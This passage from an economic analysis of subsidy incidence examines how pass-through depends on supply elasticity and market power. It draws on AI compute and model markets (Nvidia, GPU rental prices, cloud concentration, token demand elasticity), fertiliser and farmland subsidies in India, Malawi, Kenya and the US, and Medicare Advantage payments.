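| Gross margin | θ, if the demand elasticity is known | A shortage also raises margins |
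| Order backlogs and supply commitments | Supply elasticity over the next year or so | Customers may order early, or order the same thing from two suppliers |
| Price changes | Either elasticity | Costs and demand often rise together |
| Time needed to add capacity | Supply elasticity over several years | New capacity may arrive late |
| Switching costs | How hard suppliers compete for existing customers | New projects may be easier to move than old ones |

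Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of what a company sells. The same margin can go with very different pass-through rates, so a high margin does not prove that a supplier captures a subsidy. For example, if a monopolist has a constant unit cost and a margin of 75%, a small per-unit subsidy could lower its customers' price by half the subsidy, by four times the subsidy or not at all, depending on the shape of demand and on whether the company has spare capacity.

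A margin may also pay for research. For the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia reported operating expenses, which include research, of $9.2 billion, about a tenth of its gross profit of roughly $87 billion. Current research therefore accounts for little of the margin. The margin also has to compensate for many years of earlier work on chips and software, and for the risk that the work would fail. Subsidy incidence depends on how much the price rises when a subsidy adds to demand, which cannot be inferred from a single quarter's margin.

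### AI accelerators

The OECD cites an estimate that Nvidia has more than 80% of the market for GPUs used in AI. In Cournot's model, a supplier's margin equals its market share divided by the elasticity of demand, so a share of 80% and a margin of 75% imply an elasticity of about 1.07. That elasticity is plausible, but the calculation assumes that the whole margin comes from market power. If part of the margin is scarcity rent, the calculation overstates the effect of limited competition.

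Changes in the margin are more informative. Nvidia's gross margin rose only from 73.4% to 74.8% over the year, while its quarterly revenue doubled to $115.8 billion. A 20% price increase, with no change in the product or its costs, would have raised the margin to about 78%. Nvidia therefore seems unlikely to have met the surge in demand mainly by raising prices faster than costs.

The opposite may happen next quarter. Nvidia expects a gross margin of 71% to 72%, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), an automated summary of the company's filing. Direct costs would then take $28 to $29 of every $100 in revenue, up from about $25. Part of that change may come from the mix of products. Nvidia increasingly sells complete systems, whose processors, memory and networking parts have different cost structures, according to Blackwood's *Nvidia third-quarter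 revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (2026). Nvidia did not disclose how many of its new Vera Rubin systems it shipped or their average price, so its accounts do not show the effect of higher prices separately from that of higher unit sales.

Rising costs could still provide a useful test, because a per-unit subsidy works like a cut in unit cost. Shilov (2026) reports in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that Nvidia has revised its pricing strategy for fiscal 2028 in response to higher costs. To keep a margin of 75%, a company has to raise its price by $4 for every $1 of extra cost. An analyst with access to contract prices could check how close Nvidia comes to that. Demand is also growing, so the analyst would need to separate the effect of costs from that of extra orders.

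Nvidia's purchase commitments show how quickly supply might grow. Its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the latest quarter, according to secwatch.observer. A year earlier they were $50.3 billion, according to the finance chief's commentary reproduced by Boardroom Alpha. They equaled about three fiscal quarters of direct costs then and equal about thirteen now, at each date's rate of spending. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that the supply agreements run to the end of the decade and that management expects growth of about 75% in fiscal 2028.

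These figures suggest that supply is much more elastic over several years than over several months. Large cloud companies put Vera Rubin systems into production in about a month, half the time the previous generation took, so the main delay is probably in manufacturing them. If the commitments reserve factory capacity that rival chip designers would need, they may also make it harder for those rivals to expand. The same contract can therefore increase total supply and protect Nvidia's share of it.

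Cloud companies' own chips put some limit on Nvidia's prices. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta have all designed AI chips, but the OECD notes that these have typically been available only through each company's own cloud service. A small firm with a compute voucher can therefore rent such a chip only from its designer. The designers gain a bargaining advantage because they can threaten to buy less from Nvidia. Large cloud companies and similar buyers accounted for $60.1 billion, or 56%, of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the latest quarter. The remaining $47.5 billion, which had nearly tripled in a year, came from smaller AI clouds, industry and other businesses, most of which have no chip of their own to use instead.

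### Fabrication, packaging and memory

Nvidia also depends on concentrated suppliers. The OECD cites 2024 estimates that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has over 60% of contract chip-making and 90% of contracts for the most advanced chips. TSMC's leaders said that year that 99% of the world's AI accelerators used its technology. These shares do not show how TSMC and Nvidia would divide a subsidy. TSMC looks more powerful by market share, but Nvidia is a very large customer, and two companies that need each other usually negotiate a price.

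Packaging, the step after fabrication, joins chips to memory and mounts them on a base layer called a substrate. TSMC, Samsung and Intel now do more of this work themselves for advanced chips. A packaging shortage can hold back finished accelerators even when the chip factories have spare capacity. In November 2026, Nvidia announced agreements with the substrate makers Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics to expand production at existing factories. Adding equipment to an existing factory is generally quicker than building a new one, so packaging may be easier to expand than fabrication.

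Memory was probably the tightest input in late 2026. The market researcher IDC said supply agreements and locked-in AI orders took up about half of available memory capacity, as Android Authority reported in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026). Nvidia's memory commitments stood at $160 billion in August, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion*. If Nvidia's $279 billion in total purchase commitments at the time included that amount, memory made up more than half of the total.

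Memory is in short supply, and three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, hold most of the market. SK Hynix has reportedly supplied more than half of the high-bandwidth memory that accelerators use. However, the OECD describes ordinary memory as similar to a commodity, with highly cyclical prices. The same few companies have therefore sold at both high and low prices, which suggests that much of the recent price increase is scarcity rent. A subsidy that increased demand for AI servers in 2026 would probably have added to that rent, while the same subsidy during a glut might have had little effect on memory prices.

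### How concentrated is the cloud?

*Compute for Gen AI* (Copenhagen Economics, 2025) cites a widely quoted 2024 estimate by the research company IoT Analytics that the three largest cloud providers have about 75% of the market. The estimate covers all public cloud services, including ordinary storage and databases, so it does not measure the providers' share of AI compute. The same source suggests that the three might account for nearly 96% of new AI projects on public clouds, but this figure counts projects rather than money or GPU-hours and leaves out firms that run their own servers.

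Amazon Web Services, one of the three, commissioned the Copenhagen Economics study, which concludes that compute providers face growing competition. It counts more than 100 providers of compute for generative AI, and several of the newer specialists were more than doubling their revenue each year. It also cites a survey from Google Cloud, another of the three, in which 93% of AI developers and users combined several sources of compute. The study includes the caveat that these providers may not all be good substitutes for one another. A provider with a few hundred GPUs may suit a small firm fine-tuning a model but not a company training a large one.

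The UK's Competition and Markets Authority was more critical when it completed its cloud inquiry in July 2025. It found that Amazon Web Services and Microsoft each received 30% to 40% of UK customers' spending on cloud infrastructure, and that fewer than 1% of customers switched provider each year. The obstacles to switching it identified included fees for moving data and technical differences between clouds.

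The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The UK inquiry mostly covered the general cloud market, where a business may have years of data and software with one provider. Copenhagen Economics looked at AI workloads, many of them new, which are easier to place with a specialist provider. Providers may therefore compete for a voucher for a new AI project, while a refund on a firm's existing cloud bill may go to a supplier the firm is unlikely to leave.

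The price evidence in the Copenhagen Economics study is out of date. The research ended in June 2025, and its main example was a fall in GPU rental prices from peaks of $8 an hour in 2023 to less than $2 in 2024. Prices have since risen sharply.

### Rental prices as a test of scarcity

Rental prices are a better test of scarcity than the prices of new systems, because providers already own many of the machines they rent out. Expensive memory raises the cost of a new server but not the cost of running one bought two years ago. If the rent on an old machine goes up, higher production costs are unlikely to be the direct cause.

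Three sources cover the period after the Copenhagen Economics study. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* tracks one-year contracts for the H100, an Nvidia GPU from 2022. The investor Tomasz Tunguz follows an index for the newer B200. Akash Network, a marketplace for compute, quotes a median posted price from an index covering 69 providers.

| Date | What customers rented | Price per GPU-hour | Source |
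|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, at the peak | GPUs often used for generative AI | $8 | Copenhagen Economics |
| 2024 | GPUs often used for generative AI | Under $2 | Copenhagen Economics |
| October 2025 | H100, one-year contract | $1.70 | SemiAnalysis |
| March 2026 | H100, one-year contract | $2.35 | SemiAnalysis |
| Early March 2026 | B200, spot market | $2.31 | Tunguz |
| Late April 2026 | B200, spot market | $4.95 | Tunguz |
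| August 2026 | H100, on demand | $3.38 | Akash Network |

The rows are comparable only within one source, because on-demand rental usually costs more per hour than a one-year contract. The price of a one-year H100 contract rose by 38% in five months, although chips of that age normally lose value as newer models arrive. The B200 index more than doubled in about six weeks. Tunguz also reports that the gap between the B200 and the previous generation widened from $0.28 to $1.80 an hour, which implies that the older chip's price rose by around 55%.

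Quantities support the same conclusion. SemiAnalysis found that on-demand capacity for every type of GPU was sold out in early 2026, and customers who had secured machines would not give them up. With more than 100 providers in the market, a shortage is a more likely explanation than a sudden increase in market power. The August figure and the further increases Nebius announced for October suggest that supply was still tight in the second half of the year.

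Rents earlier fell by three-quarters within about a year, so supply can catch up with demand fairly quickly, although part of that fall came from older chips losing value. The same voucher scheme could therefore have had quite different results in 2024, when providers had to compete for customers, and in early 2026, when they had no spare machines.

### Investment that returns as cloud spending

Some demand for compute comes from companies the cloud providers have invested in. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reported on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The agreements committed the developers to spend a large part of the investment on their partners' cloud services. The FTC staff warned that such partnerships could make it harder for the developers to switch providers and affect other companies' access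 to compute and skilled engineers.

In a larger deal that November, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft up to $5 billion, while Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of compute from Microsoft's Azure, according to Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025). The investments would cover at most half of that purchase. Anthropic will need to find the rest elsewhere, so Microsoft and Nvidia are not simply funding their own sales.

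When a cloud provider invests in an AI developer that buys its computing services, prices and demand become harder to interpret. The developer might accept a high price for compute in return for a generous investment, in which case its cloud bill overstates what it really pays. A backlog of cloud orders may also partly reflect the provider's own investment decisions. Estimates of supply or demand based on these figures should, where possible, separate purchases by partners from those by unrelated customers.

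Partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers also affect who would gain from a subsidy. If a government helps small firms pay for an AI model, the developer may use more compute from its cloud partner, and the partner's stake in the developer may become more valuable. The cloud company could therefore benefit even if its price per GPU-hour never changed.

### Prices and competition among models

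Competition looks strongest in the market for AI models, where prices have fallen quickly. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can buy access to many models. (Two of the four researchers worked at Microsoft and one at Amazon.) The price of matching GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, fell by a factor of about 1,000 in two years. Suppliers charge by the token, a small unit of text. But the average price customers paid per token hardly changed, because they moved to better models.

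Prices have fallen unevenly. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that the price of the cheapest group of models halves every 1.1 years and that of mid-range models every 1.55 years, but finds no clear trend for the most advanced models. A supplier can capture part of a subsidy even while prices fall. If a price would have dropped by 40% without a subsidy and drops by only 30% with one, the supplier has kept part of the money. Comparing the price with last year's would miss this, so an evaluation needs to compare it with the price expected without the subsidy.

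Open models, whose weights anyone can download, limit what other developers can charge. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) calculates that the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December 2026. Many cloud providers can host the same open model, and by late 2025 some models had more than 20 hosts. In the 2026 journal version of their OpenRouter study, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis find that open models cost about 90% less than comparable closed ones.

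Customers have nevertheless been slow to use open models, whose share of OpenRouter usage peaked at about 45% in August 2025 and fell to 25% by December. The benchmarks may miss differences that customers notice, or customers may highly value support, privacy or a familiar brand. In either case, a rival that charges a tenth of the price limits a closed developer's market power less than the price gap would suggest.

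Overall concentration has fallen. A common measure, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), is the sum of the squared percentage market shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* reports that the index fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years, equivalent to going from about two equal competitors to about five. In Cournot's model, θ is the index divided by 10,000, so it would have dropped from 0.46 to 0.21.

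The overall figure can understate concentration in a particular use. Demirer and colleagues calculate an HHI of 3,000 to 5,000 for programming, health, marketing and many other uses, and close to 8,000 for translation. They caution that a category of use is not necessarily a separate market. Suppliers might still face less competition for a voucher restricted to translation software than for one that covers any AI tool.

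Prices of closed models also rarely change. Demirer and colleagues found a price change in 0.9% of usage-weighted weekly observations for closed models and 10.5% for open ones. Most closed models stay at their launch price for as long as they are on sale. If a subsidy began while a model was on sale, it would probably appear to reach buyers in full, because any change in price in response would come only with the developer's next model.

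### How demand for AI responds to price

Demirer and colleagues also provide one of the few estimates of demand elasticity for AI. They used 32,539 daily observations of open models that several providers host on OpenRouter. When one host changes its price and the others do not, the model's quality stays the same, so the change in that host's share of tokens shows how customers respond to price. They controlled for each host's speed and other features, for lasting differences between hosts, and for daily changes in each model's popularity.

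The preferred estimate of the price elasticity is 1.11, with a standard error of 0.22, so values from about 0.7 to 1.5 are consistent with the data. A simpler comparison across models gives only 0.55 because better models tend to cost more and attract more users, which hides part of the effect of price.

This estimate is probably too high for a subsidy that applies to every host. Much of the response to price comes from customers switching between hosts, which a general price cut would give them no reason to do. OpenRouter's software also sends some requests to cheaper hosts automatically. Demirer and colleagues therefore expect total demand to be considerably less elastic in the short run.

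Two other estimates based on OpenRouter data are similar. Lisk (2026) finds an average elasticity of 0.78 or 1.10, depending on the assumed number of potential purchases outside the marketplace. The blogger whoisnnamdi, in *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, finds almost exactly one. All three estimates come from the same marketplace, where switching is unusually easy, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate sources.

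Estimates this low are also puzzling, because a supplier whose own demand has an elasticity below 1 could raise its price, sell less and still take in more money. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) uses this reasoning to test estimates for model suppliers, and Lisk's lower figure would fail. Customers may need months to move their work, in which case day-to-day data understate how much business a supplier would eventually lose after a price rise. Suppliers may also be keeping prices low to build up their customer base.

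To convert the elasticity of demand for tokens into one for GPU-hours, suppose compute makes up half the price of a token and each token needs a fixed amount of compute. A 1% increase in the price of compute then raises the price of tokens by 0.5%, so an elasticity of 1.1 for tokens implies 0.55 for compute. The half share is an assumption, since model companies rarely publish their costs in enough detail to check it.

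### An illustrative range for pass-through

Together, these estimates suggest a demand elasticity of about 0.5 to 1.1 for a broad subsidy on AI models or compute. There is no comparable estimate for supply, so the table assumes an elasticity of 0.1 during a shortage and 4 once companies have had several years to expand. The last row adds the θ implied by the latest concentration index for models (0.21) and a straight-line demand curve.

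| Pass-through rate | Demand elasticity 0.5 | Demand elasticity 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Shortage, competitive suppliers | 17% | 8% |
| Several years to expand, competitive suppliers | 89% | 78% |
| Several years to expand, some market power | 78% | 70% |

The illustrative range therefore runs from about 8% to 89%, which is too wide to predict the result of any particular programme. Changing the supply assumption moves the result by about 70 percentage points, compared with about 10 for the demand elasticity. An analyst with limited time would thus learn more from finding out how quickly suppliers can add capacity than from refining the estimate of demand.

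The true rate could also fall outside this range. Successive markups would lower it, and some demand curves would push it above 100%. The range assumes that the subsidy covers every purchase in the market, so it does not apply to a small scheme, whose recipients could keep nearly all of their subsidy.

The rental prices and the memory shortage suggest that the rate for a broad compute subsidy introduced in late 2026 would start towards the lower end of the range. Nvidia's supply agreements suggest that the rate would rise over several years, provided the new capacity arrives on time and private demand does not absorb it all.

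## Evidence from farm inputs

Farm subsidies are a useful comparison for AI subsidies because fertiliser resembles compute in some ways. A few large companies make much of it, it trades at world prices, and new factories take years to build. Farmland is a simpler case because its supply hardly grows. Applying any of these results to AI still means inferring from a different market.

### India and the choice of reference price

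From 1977 the Indian government fixed the price farmers paid for nitrogen fertiliser. It also set a "retention price" for manufacturers, based on their costs, and paid them the difference between the two prices. Farmers' bills can't be used to work out who gained from this scheme, because the government set the price farmers paid.

Analysts therefore used the price of imported fertiliser as a reference. Sharma and Thaker (2009) describe the best-known estimate, by Gulati and Narayanan, in *Fertilizer Subsidy in India*. It treats the import price as what farmers would have paid without the subsidy. It counts the difference between that price and what farmers actually pay as their gain, and the rest of the government's spending as the fertiliser industry's gain. By this method, farmers received an average of 67.5% of the subsidy between 1981–82 and 2000–01, which led to the common claim that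 about a third goes to industry.

Much depends on the reference price. In an invented example, a farmer pays ₹5 a kilo, the factory receives ₹10 and the government pays the difference.

| Assumed price without the subsidy | Farmers' gain per kilo | Industry's extra revenue per kilo | Industry's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ₹7 | ₹2 | ₹3 | 60% |
| ₹8 | ₹3 | ₹2 | 40% |
| ₹9.50 | ₹4.50 | ₹0.50 | 10% |

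Government spending, the prices farmers pay and the prices factories receive are the same in every row. A change in the world price can therefore shift the measured split even if nothing changes in India. This may explain part of the rise in farmers' estimated share, from 25% in the three years to 1983–84 to 76% in the three years to 1995–96.

Sharma and Thaker reject the one-third figure for two reasons. First, India is too large a buyer to take the world price as given. It accounted for 18% of world urea imports in 2007–08, more than any other country, and world prices tended to be higher when it imported more. If India had closed its factories and bought abroad instead, it would have paid more than the observed import price. Second, world fertiliser markets are far from fully competitive. Six countries supplied 97% of potash exports, for example, so the import price may include a large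 markup.

The first objection is sound in principle, but correcting for it could raise or lower the estimate of farmers' gains. Without the subsidy, Indian farmers would also have bought less fertiliser, which would have lowered the world price. In that case, farmers gained less than the standard method estimates, and some of the money went to foreign exporters, who are left out when the gains are split between Indian farmers and Indian industry. The net effect depends on how many Indian factories would have closed and how much less fertiliser farmers would have bought. The link between India's imports and world prices is not enough to determine it, since rising energy costs or growing demand elsewhere could have affected both.

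The industry's share was not all profit, because some of the extra revenue paid for costly raw materials. In July 2005 the government's rates for urea averaged ₹6,823 a tonne for factories that used natural gas and ₹15,724 for those that used naphtha, a more expensive oil product.

Because the retail price was fixed, the government also paid for every increase in suppliers' prices. Farmers paid the same from 2002 while world prices rose sharply, and the annual subsidy bill grew from about ₹110 billion in 2002–03 to ₹758 billion in 2008–09. Under a 50% refund, buyers would have paid half of each increase and had some reason to buy less.

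### Displaced purchases in Malawi

Malawi expanded its subsidies for small farmers in 2005, after a drought, using vouchers for cheap seed and fertiliser. Ricker-Gilbert, Jayne and Chirwa (2011) estimated how much of the subsidised fertiliser replaced purchases that farmers would have made anyway. Holden (2019), in *Economics of Farm Input Subsidies in Africa*, reports that they found each subsidised kilo displaced 0.22 kilos of commercial purchases, so distributing 100 kilos increased total use by about 78 kilos. Displacement was lower among poor households (18%) than among rich ones (30%), who could more easily have paid the full price.

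Displacement differs from a price rise. A farmer who would have bought 22 kilos at full price, but gets them at a discount, keeps the saving. The commercial dealer loses a sale, but the supplier's price need not change. When a subsidy raises the price, sellers receive money that farmers would otherwise have kept. Displacement also reduces the upward pressure on prices, because the programme adds less to total demand.

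Displacement raises the government's cost for each additional purchase. If the subsidy costs $1 a kilo and 22% of subsidized purchases replace ones farmers would have made anyway, each additional kilo costs the government $1.28.

The amount of displacement varies with the market. Holden cites research from Zambia in which displacement averaged 13%, but was 23% where commercial sellers were well established and 7% where they were not. In the Kano area of Nigeria, where private sellers were scarce, a subsidy programme increased commercial purchases.

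Holden also cites estimates that theft, fake vouchers and other forms of diversion kept 36% of the value of Malawi's subsidy from reaching farmers over five years, compared with 23% in Zambia and 19% in Kenya. Comparing list prices would not reveal this loss. Diversion could also distort estimates of displacement, because farmers who buy diverted fertiliser from a trader may report it as an ordinary commercial purchase.

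### Slow price cuts in Kenya

Kenya imports all its fertiliser, so prices in its shops can show how supplier prices affect what buyers pay. In *Global shocks and local sellers*, Willwerth, Khaemba and colleagues analysed monthly prices that the research firm AgNexus collected from 1,308 shops between July 2020 and December 2023. The prices were for diammonium phosphate (DAP), the country's most widely used fertiliser. To study how quickly retail prices followed import prices, the researchers used the 84 shops with nearly complete records.

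When the import price changes, the gap between it and a shop's price moves away from its usual size. Shops corrected 34% of that deviation within a month when world prices were rising, but only 23% when they were falling. At those rates, about 71% of an increase would reach farmers after three months, but only 54% of a decrease.

Market power among importers and wholesalers could explain the difference. Nine companies blended and wholesaled 90% of Kenya's fertiliser in 2023, while more than 10,000 shops sold it. Shop prices converged with each other faster than they did with import prices, which is consistent with a delay further up the supply chain. But farmers may also have found it hard to compare prices, and Willwerth and colleagues could not test which explanation was right.

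The government responded to the crisis by buying fertiliser and selling it through public depots at discounts of 41% to 55%. It had previously given farmers electronic vouchers to use in shops. Depot sales began in February 2023, when world prices were already falling.

The programme appears to have slowed price cuts further. The study's estimates imply that a shop next to a depot closed only about 10% of the price gap each month when world prices were falling, compared with 21% without the programme. Shops further from a depot adjusted faster. Dealers had bought their stock at high prices, and many held on to it instead of selling at a loss when customers went to the depots. Farmers who still used those shops may therefore have paid high prices for longer.

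This does not mean that dealers captured the subsidy, because they were losing business to the programme. Willwerth and colleagues cite estimates that it displaced commercial fertiliser equal to between 22% and 57% of the amount it distributed. Their results are less certain than the size of the dataset suggests, because the 84 shops included relatively few small ones and distance from a depot is only a rough measure of exposure to the programme. The study suggests that a subsidy can affect people who don't receive it by changing how fast prices move as well as how much.

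### Who gains when land is scarce

As in the earlier example with fixed capacity, the owner of a fixed input can gain from a subsidy without market power. If the government pays $20 an acre to whoever farms the land, a farmer looking for a field can offer $20 an acre more in rent and be no worse off, so competition among farmers should push rents up by $20 an acre.

Actual rents in the United States seem to have risen by much less. Kirwan (2009), in *The Incidence of U.S. Agricultural Subsidies on Farmland Rental Rates*, finds that landowners received 25% of the subsidy and their tenant farmers kept 75%. Kirwan compares individual farms' records from the 1992 and 1997 agricultural censuses, before and after a 1996 reform changed their payments.

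Better land can attract both higher rents and larger subsidies, so simply comparing farms would be misleading. Kirwan looked at changes on the same farm, after allowing for changes common to its county, such as the weather. Farmers and landlords also often agree on rents before they know what the government will pay. Actual payments are therefore an imperfect measure of expected payments, which can make the effect on rents look too small. Kirwan used instrumental variables, a statistical method, to correct for this.

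Landlords received a larger share where the local rental market was more competitive. This suggests that where competition was weaker, some tenants could keep rents down because landlords had few other farmers to choose from, a form of buyer market power called monopsony. The opposite pattern occurs when sellers have market power.

Using data on individual fields, Kirwan and Roberts find in *Who Really Benefits from Agricultural Subsidies?* that landlords received 10 to 25 cents of each subsidy dollar. Their share was smaller when the tenant ran a larger farm or had rented the land for longer.

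Studies of land prices can find larger gains for landowners than studies of rents do. *The Buck Stops Where* finds that subsidies significantly affect land values and concludes that landowners are the real beneficiaries. Rent reflects the subsidy payments expected during a lease, while the price of land reflects the payments buyers expect over many years. If a farm is sold after a subsidy has raised its price, the seller keeps the gain and the buyer starts with a larger mortgage.

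In *The Capitalization of Agricultural Subsidies into Land Prices*, Ciaian, Baldoni and colleagues (2021) review this research and report that most studies find only part of a subsidy passes into land prices, though estimates vary widely. The evidence that landowners gain is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular estimate of how much, and estimates based on rents a few years after a reform may understate the long-run gain.

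### The 2026 dispute over American farm aid

In 2026 American officials began to ask whether payments to farmers were raising the price of seed and fertiliser. The Trump administration was providing $12 billion in aid, and leaders of the Senate Agriculture Committee were discussing another $15 billion. Agriculture Secretary Brooke Rollins said that input costs seemed to rise after payments did, according to the farm news service Agri-Pulse. Several economists agreed that aid could keep costs high. Krista Swanson of the National Corn Growers Association pointed out that the government publishes its payment rates, so suppliers know how much farmers are about to receive.

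Some evidence suggests that farm payments and costs rise together. Crop farmers received $120 billion in federal payments from 2014 to 2023, according to an analysis by Ohio State and Illinois researchers that Agri-Pulse reported. Between 2012–13 and 2023–24, average cropland prices rose by 52% and rents by 21%. But the government gives emergency aid when profits are low, and high input costs are one reason for low profits. Payments and costs would therefore tend to rise together even if payments didn't affect prices.

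Officials also accused suppliers of fixing prices. In January, Deputy Agriculture Secretary Stephen Vaden said the fertiliser companies Nutrien and Mosaic were working to "collude" to limit supply. The Justice Department began examining whether they and three other producers had colluded (RFD-TV, *DOJ Probes Fertilizer Pricing as Farmers Shoulder Tight Margins, More Rising Costs*). The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) ran its own inquiry, which was nearing completion in August (Clarksen, 2026, *USDA fertilizer investigation nears completion as farm groups push for pricing transparency*).

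An investigator would need to show that the companies charged more because of the farm aid. Proof of collusion would not be enough, because a cartel can overcharge customers who receive no subsidy, and an accusation or an open investigation does not establish collusion.

Supply costs and shortages are another possible explanation. An analyst told Agri-Pulse that China had cut its phosphate exports by about half while American production was also falling. Import tariffs also added to costs. The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free trade, cites a North Dakota State University study which found that wholesale DAP prices rose by 3.42 times the tariff cost in August 2025. An increase that large probably had other causes too, such as the phosphate shortage.

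The 2022 spike in fertiliser prices also appears to have come from the world market. American farmers' spending on fertiliser that year was 46.5% above its 2012–2020 average, according to farmdoc daily (2024). Prices also rose sharply in Kenya, after a jump in energy costs, Chinese export restrictions and the war in Ukraine. American farm aid is unlikely to have been the main cause in both countries.

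A rough calculation supports this view. The United States used 13% of the world's fertiliser in 2007–08, according to Sharma and Thaker. If aid leads American farmers to use 2% more, world demand rises by 0.26%. With an assumed elasticity of 0.5 for demand and 0.25 for supply, the world price then rises by only about 0.35%. The effect could be larger if tariffs and transport costs separate the American market from the rest of the world.

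Aid could have more effect on seed prices. Two companies supplied almost 72% of the corn seed American farmers planted, according to a 2023 USDA study cited in Farm Policy News' *DOJ, USDA to Examine Rising Farm Input Costs* (2025). Unlike sellers of a standard world commodity, these two companies can set prices for American customers.

*Subsidy Incidence in the Presence of Bertrand Suppliers of Complementary Inputs* models a farmer who needs both land and seed, each from a supplier that sets its own price. In the model, a subsidy tied to production raises both prices, even if the government links it only to the land. This prediction applies less directly to aid that farmers can spend on anything. Such aid raises demand for seed only if it leads farmers to plant more than they otherwise would, for example by keeping poor land in use.

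To measure the effect, researchers would need to compare farmers who received different amounts for reasons unrelated to their costs. farmdoc daily (2023) describes a similar method, used for an earlier aid programme, that compared grain storage in states that received more money with storage in states that received less. The method could show whether seed companies charged more in states with higher payments. It would not detect a price increase that was the same in every state, which may be the most important kind for fertiliser.

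The question was still open in October, when the government announced another $8 billion, this time for fuel costs. As of 5 November, it had not decided who would qualify or how to calculate the payments, according to RFD-TV's *Fuel Costs Surge As Farm Input Pressure Intensifies* (2026).

### Which features carry over to compute

Kenya's fertiliser supply chain is similar in structure to that of AI. Its many shops depend on a few importers and wholesalers, much as cloud providers depend on a few chip companies. An analyst who looked only at the number of shops or cloud providers might overestimate how quickly price cuts reach customers.

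World prices matter for both fertiliser and compute, so the size of the subsidising country matters too. Kenya uses about 0.4% of the world's fertiliser, so its government can treat the world price as fixed, whereas India buys enough to affect it. Most national compute programmes are probably closer to Kenya's position, which makes the world price of a GPU-hour a reasonable reference for them. A very large programme could change the price it was using as a reference, and so could one that covered only a small group of local providers.

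Fertiliser and chip production are also both slow to expand. The American Farm Bureau Federation's economist expects no short-term price relief from efforts to increase fertiliser supply, according to RFD-TV's *USDA Efforts to Boost Fertilizer Supply Will Not Ease Short-Term Price Pressure*. Chip production takes years to expand, but it can grow far more than the supply of farmland, so the evidence on farmland rents is a better guide to data-centre sites with scarce power connections than to GPUs.

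Displacement may be higher for compute than it was for farm inputs in Malawi. In Zambia, displacement was greatest where farmers already had good access to commercial sellers, and most firms that qualify for compute subsidies can already rent from a cloud provider.

Comparing prices over time is much harder for compute than for fertilizer. A tonne of urea is the same product every year, while new chips and models keep changing what a customer gets for the same money. An analyst has to estimate both the price without the subsidy and the quality suppliers would have offered at that price.

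Compute is also a rented service, so a cloud provider earns nothing from idle machines, whereas Kenyan dealers could keep unsold fertiliser for the next season. The provider therefore has a stronger reason to cut prices quickly when it loses customers, unless long contracts already cover most of its capacity. Diversion should also be easier to detect than it was in Nigeria, where smugglers carried subsidised fertiliser into neighbouring countries. A cloud provider can record which account used each GPU-hour, although a company could still resell its access.

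## Evidence from medicines and health insurance

None of the farm studies could compare the same subsidy in markets with one, two or several sellers. Researchers can come close to that comparison with American health insurance, because the government subsidises insurers in hundreds of counties, and the number of competing insurers varies from county to county.

### Private Medicare plans

Medicare is the US government's health insurance, mainly for people aged 65 and over. Members can leave the public plan for a private one through Medicare Advantage, and more than half have done so, according to *Ten high-priority areas for health policy research in 2026-2027*. The government pays the private insurer a monthly amount for each member, and the insurer may also charge the member a premium. Because the subsidy goes to the insurer, members gain only if the insurer cuts premiums or improves benefits.

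*Do Larger Health Insurance Subsidies Benefit Patients or Producers?* (Cabral, Geruso and Mahoney, 2014) studies a law that Congress passed in December 2000. The law set a minimum monthly payment per member of $525 in counties in metropolitan areas of at least 250,000 people, and $475 elsewhere. These floors raised payments in 72% of counties, by an average of about $600 a year, or 12%.

The study uses a difference-in-differences design, which compares changes in two groups over the same period. Suppose insurers in one urban county would have received $445 a month without the law. The floor gives them an extra $80, while insurers in a county already above the floor get nothing extra. If premiums fall by $36 more in the first county than in the second, insurers have passed on 45% of the extra money. The comparison removes the effects of lasting differences between counties and of changes that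 affect all of them. It would still mislead if premiums in the two groups were already diverging, but Cabral and colleagues found no sign of that between 1997 and 2000. Premiums also dropped in February 2001, the first month the regulator let insurers change them.

Each extra dollar of subsidy lowered premiums by 30 cents in the first year and 45 cents by the third. Another 9 cents reached patients as better benefits, mainly lower charges for seeing a doctor and better coverage for hearing aids, for a total of 54 cents (95% confidence interval 37 to 71 cents). Patients' ratings of their plans did not improve, so the researchers probably did not miss much other benefit to patients. Under Weyl and Fabinger's formula, passing on 54% of the subsidy means that patients gained between $0.54 and $1.17 for every dollar that suppliers gained, depending on the insurers' market power.

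Insurers passed on much more of the extra money where they faced more competition. In counties with a single insurer, 13% reached consumers through lower premiums, compared with 74% in counties with three or more. When counties were grouped by the concentration index, the figures were 13% in the more concentrated counties and 63% in the less concentrated ones. Cabral and colleagues call this evidence suggestive because the law changed payments, not the number of insurers. Counties with few insurers also tend to have small populations and may differ in other ways that affect premiums.

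The 13% figure is well below the 50% that the monopoly formula predicts for a straight-line demand curve. The demand curve may have a different shape, or hospitals and doctors with their own market power may have raised their charges to insurers. In the 2019 SIEPR summary *Who Benefits from Increasing Health Insurance Subsidies*, Cabral writes that the study does not show how insurers and medical providers divided the rest of the money. Cabral thinks insurers probably kept most of it.

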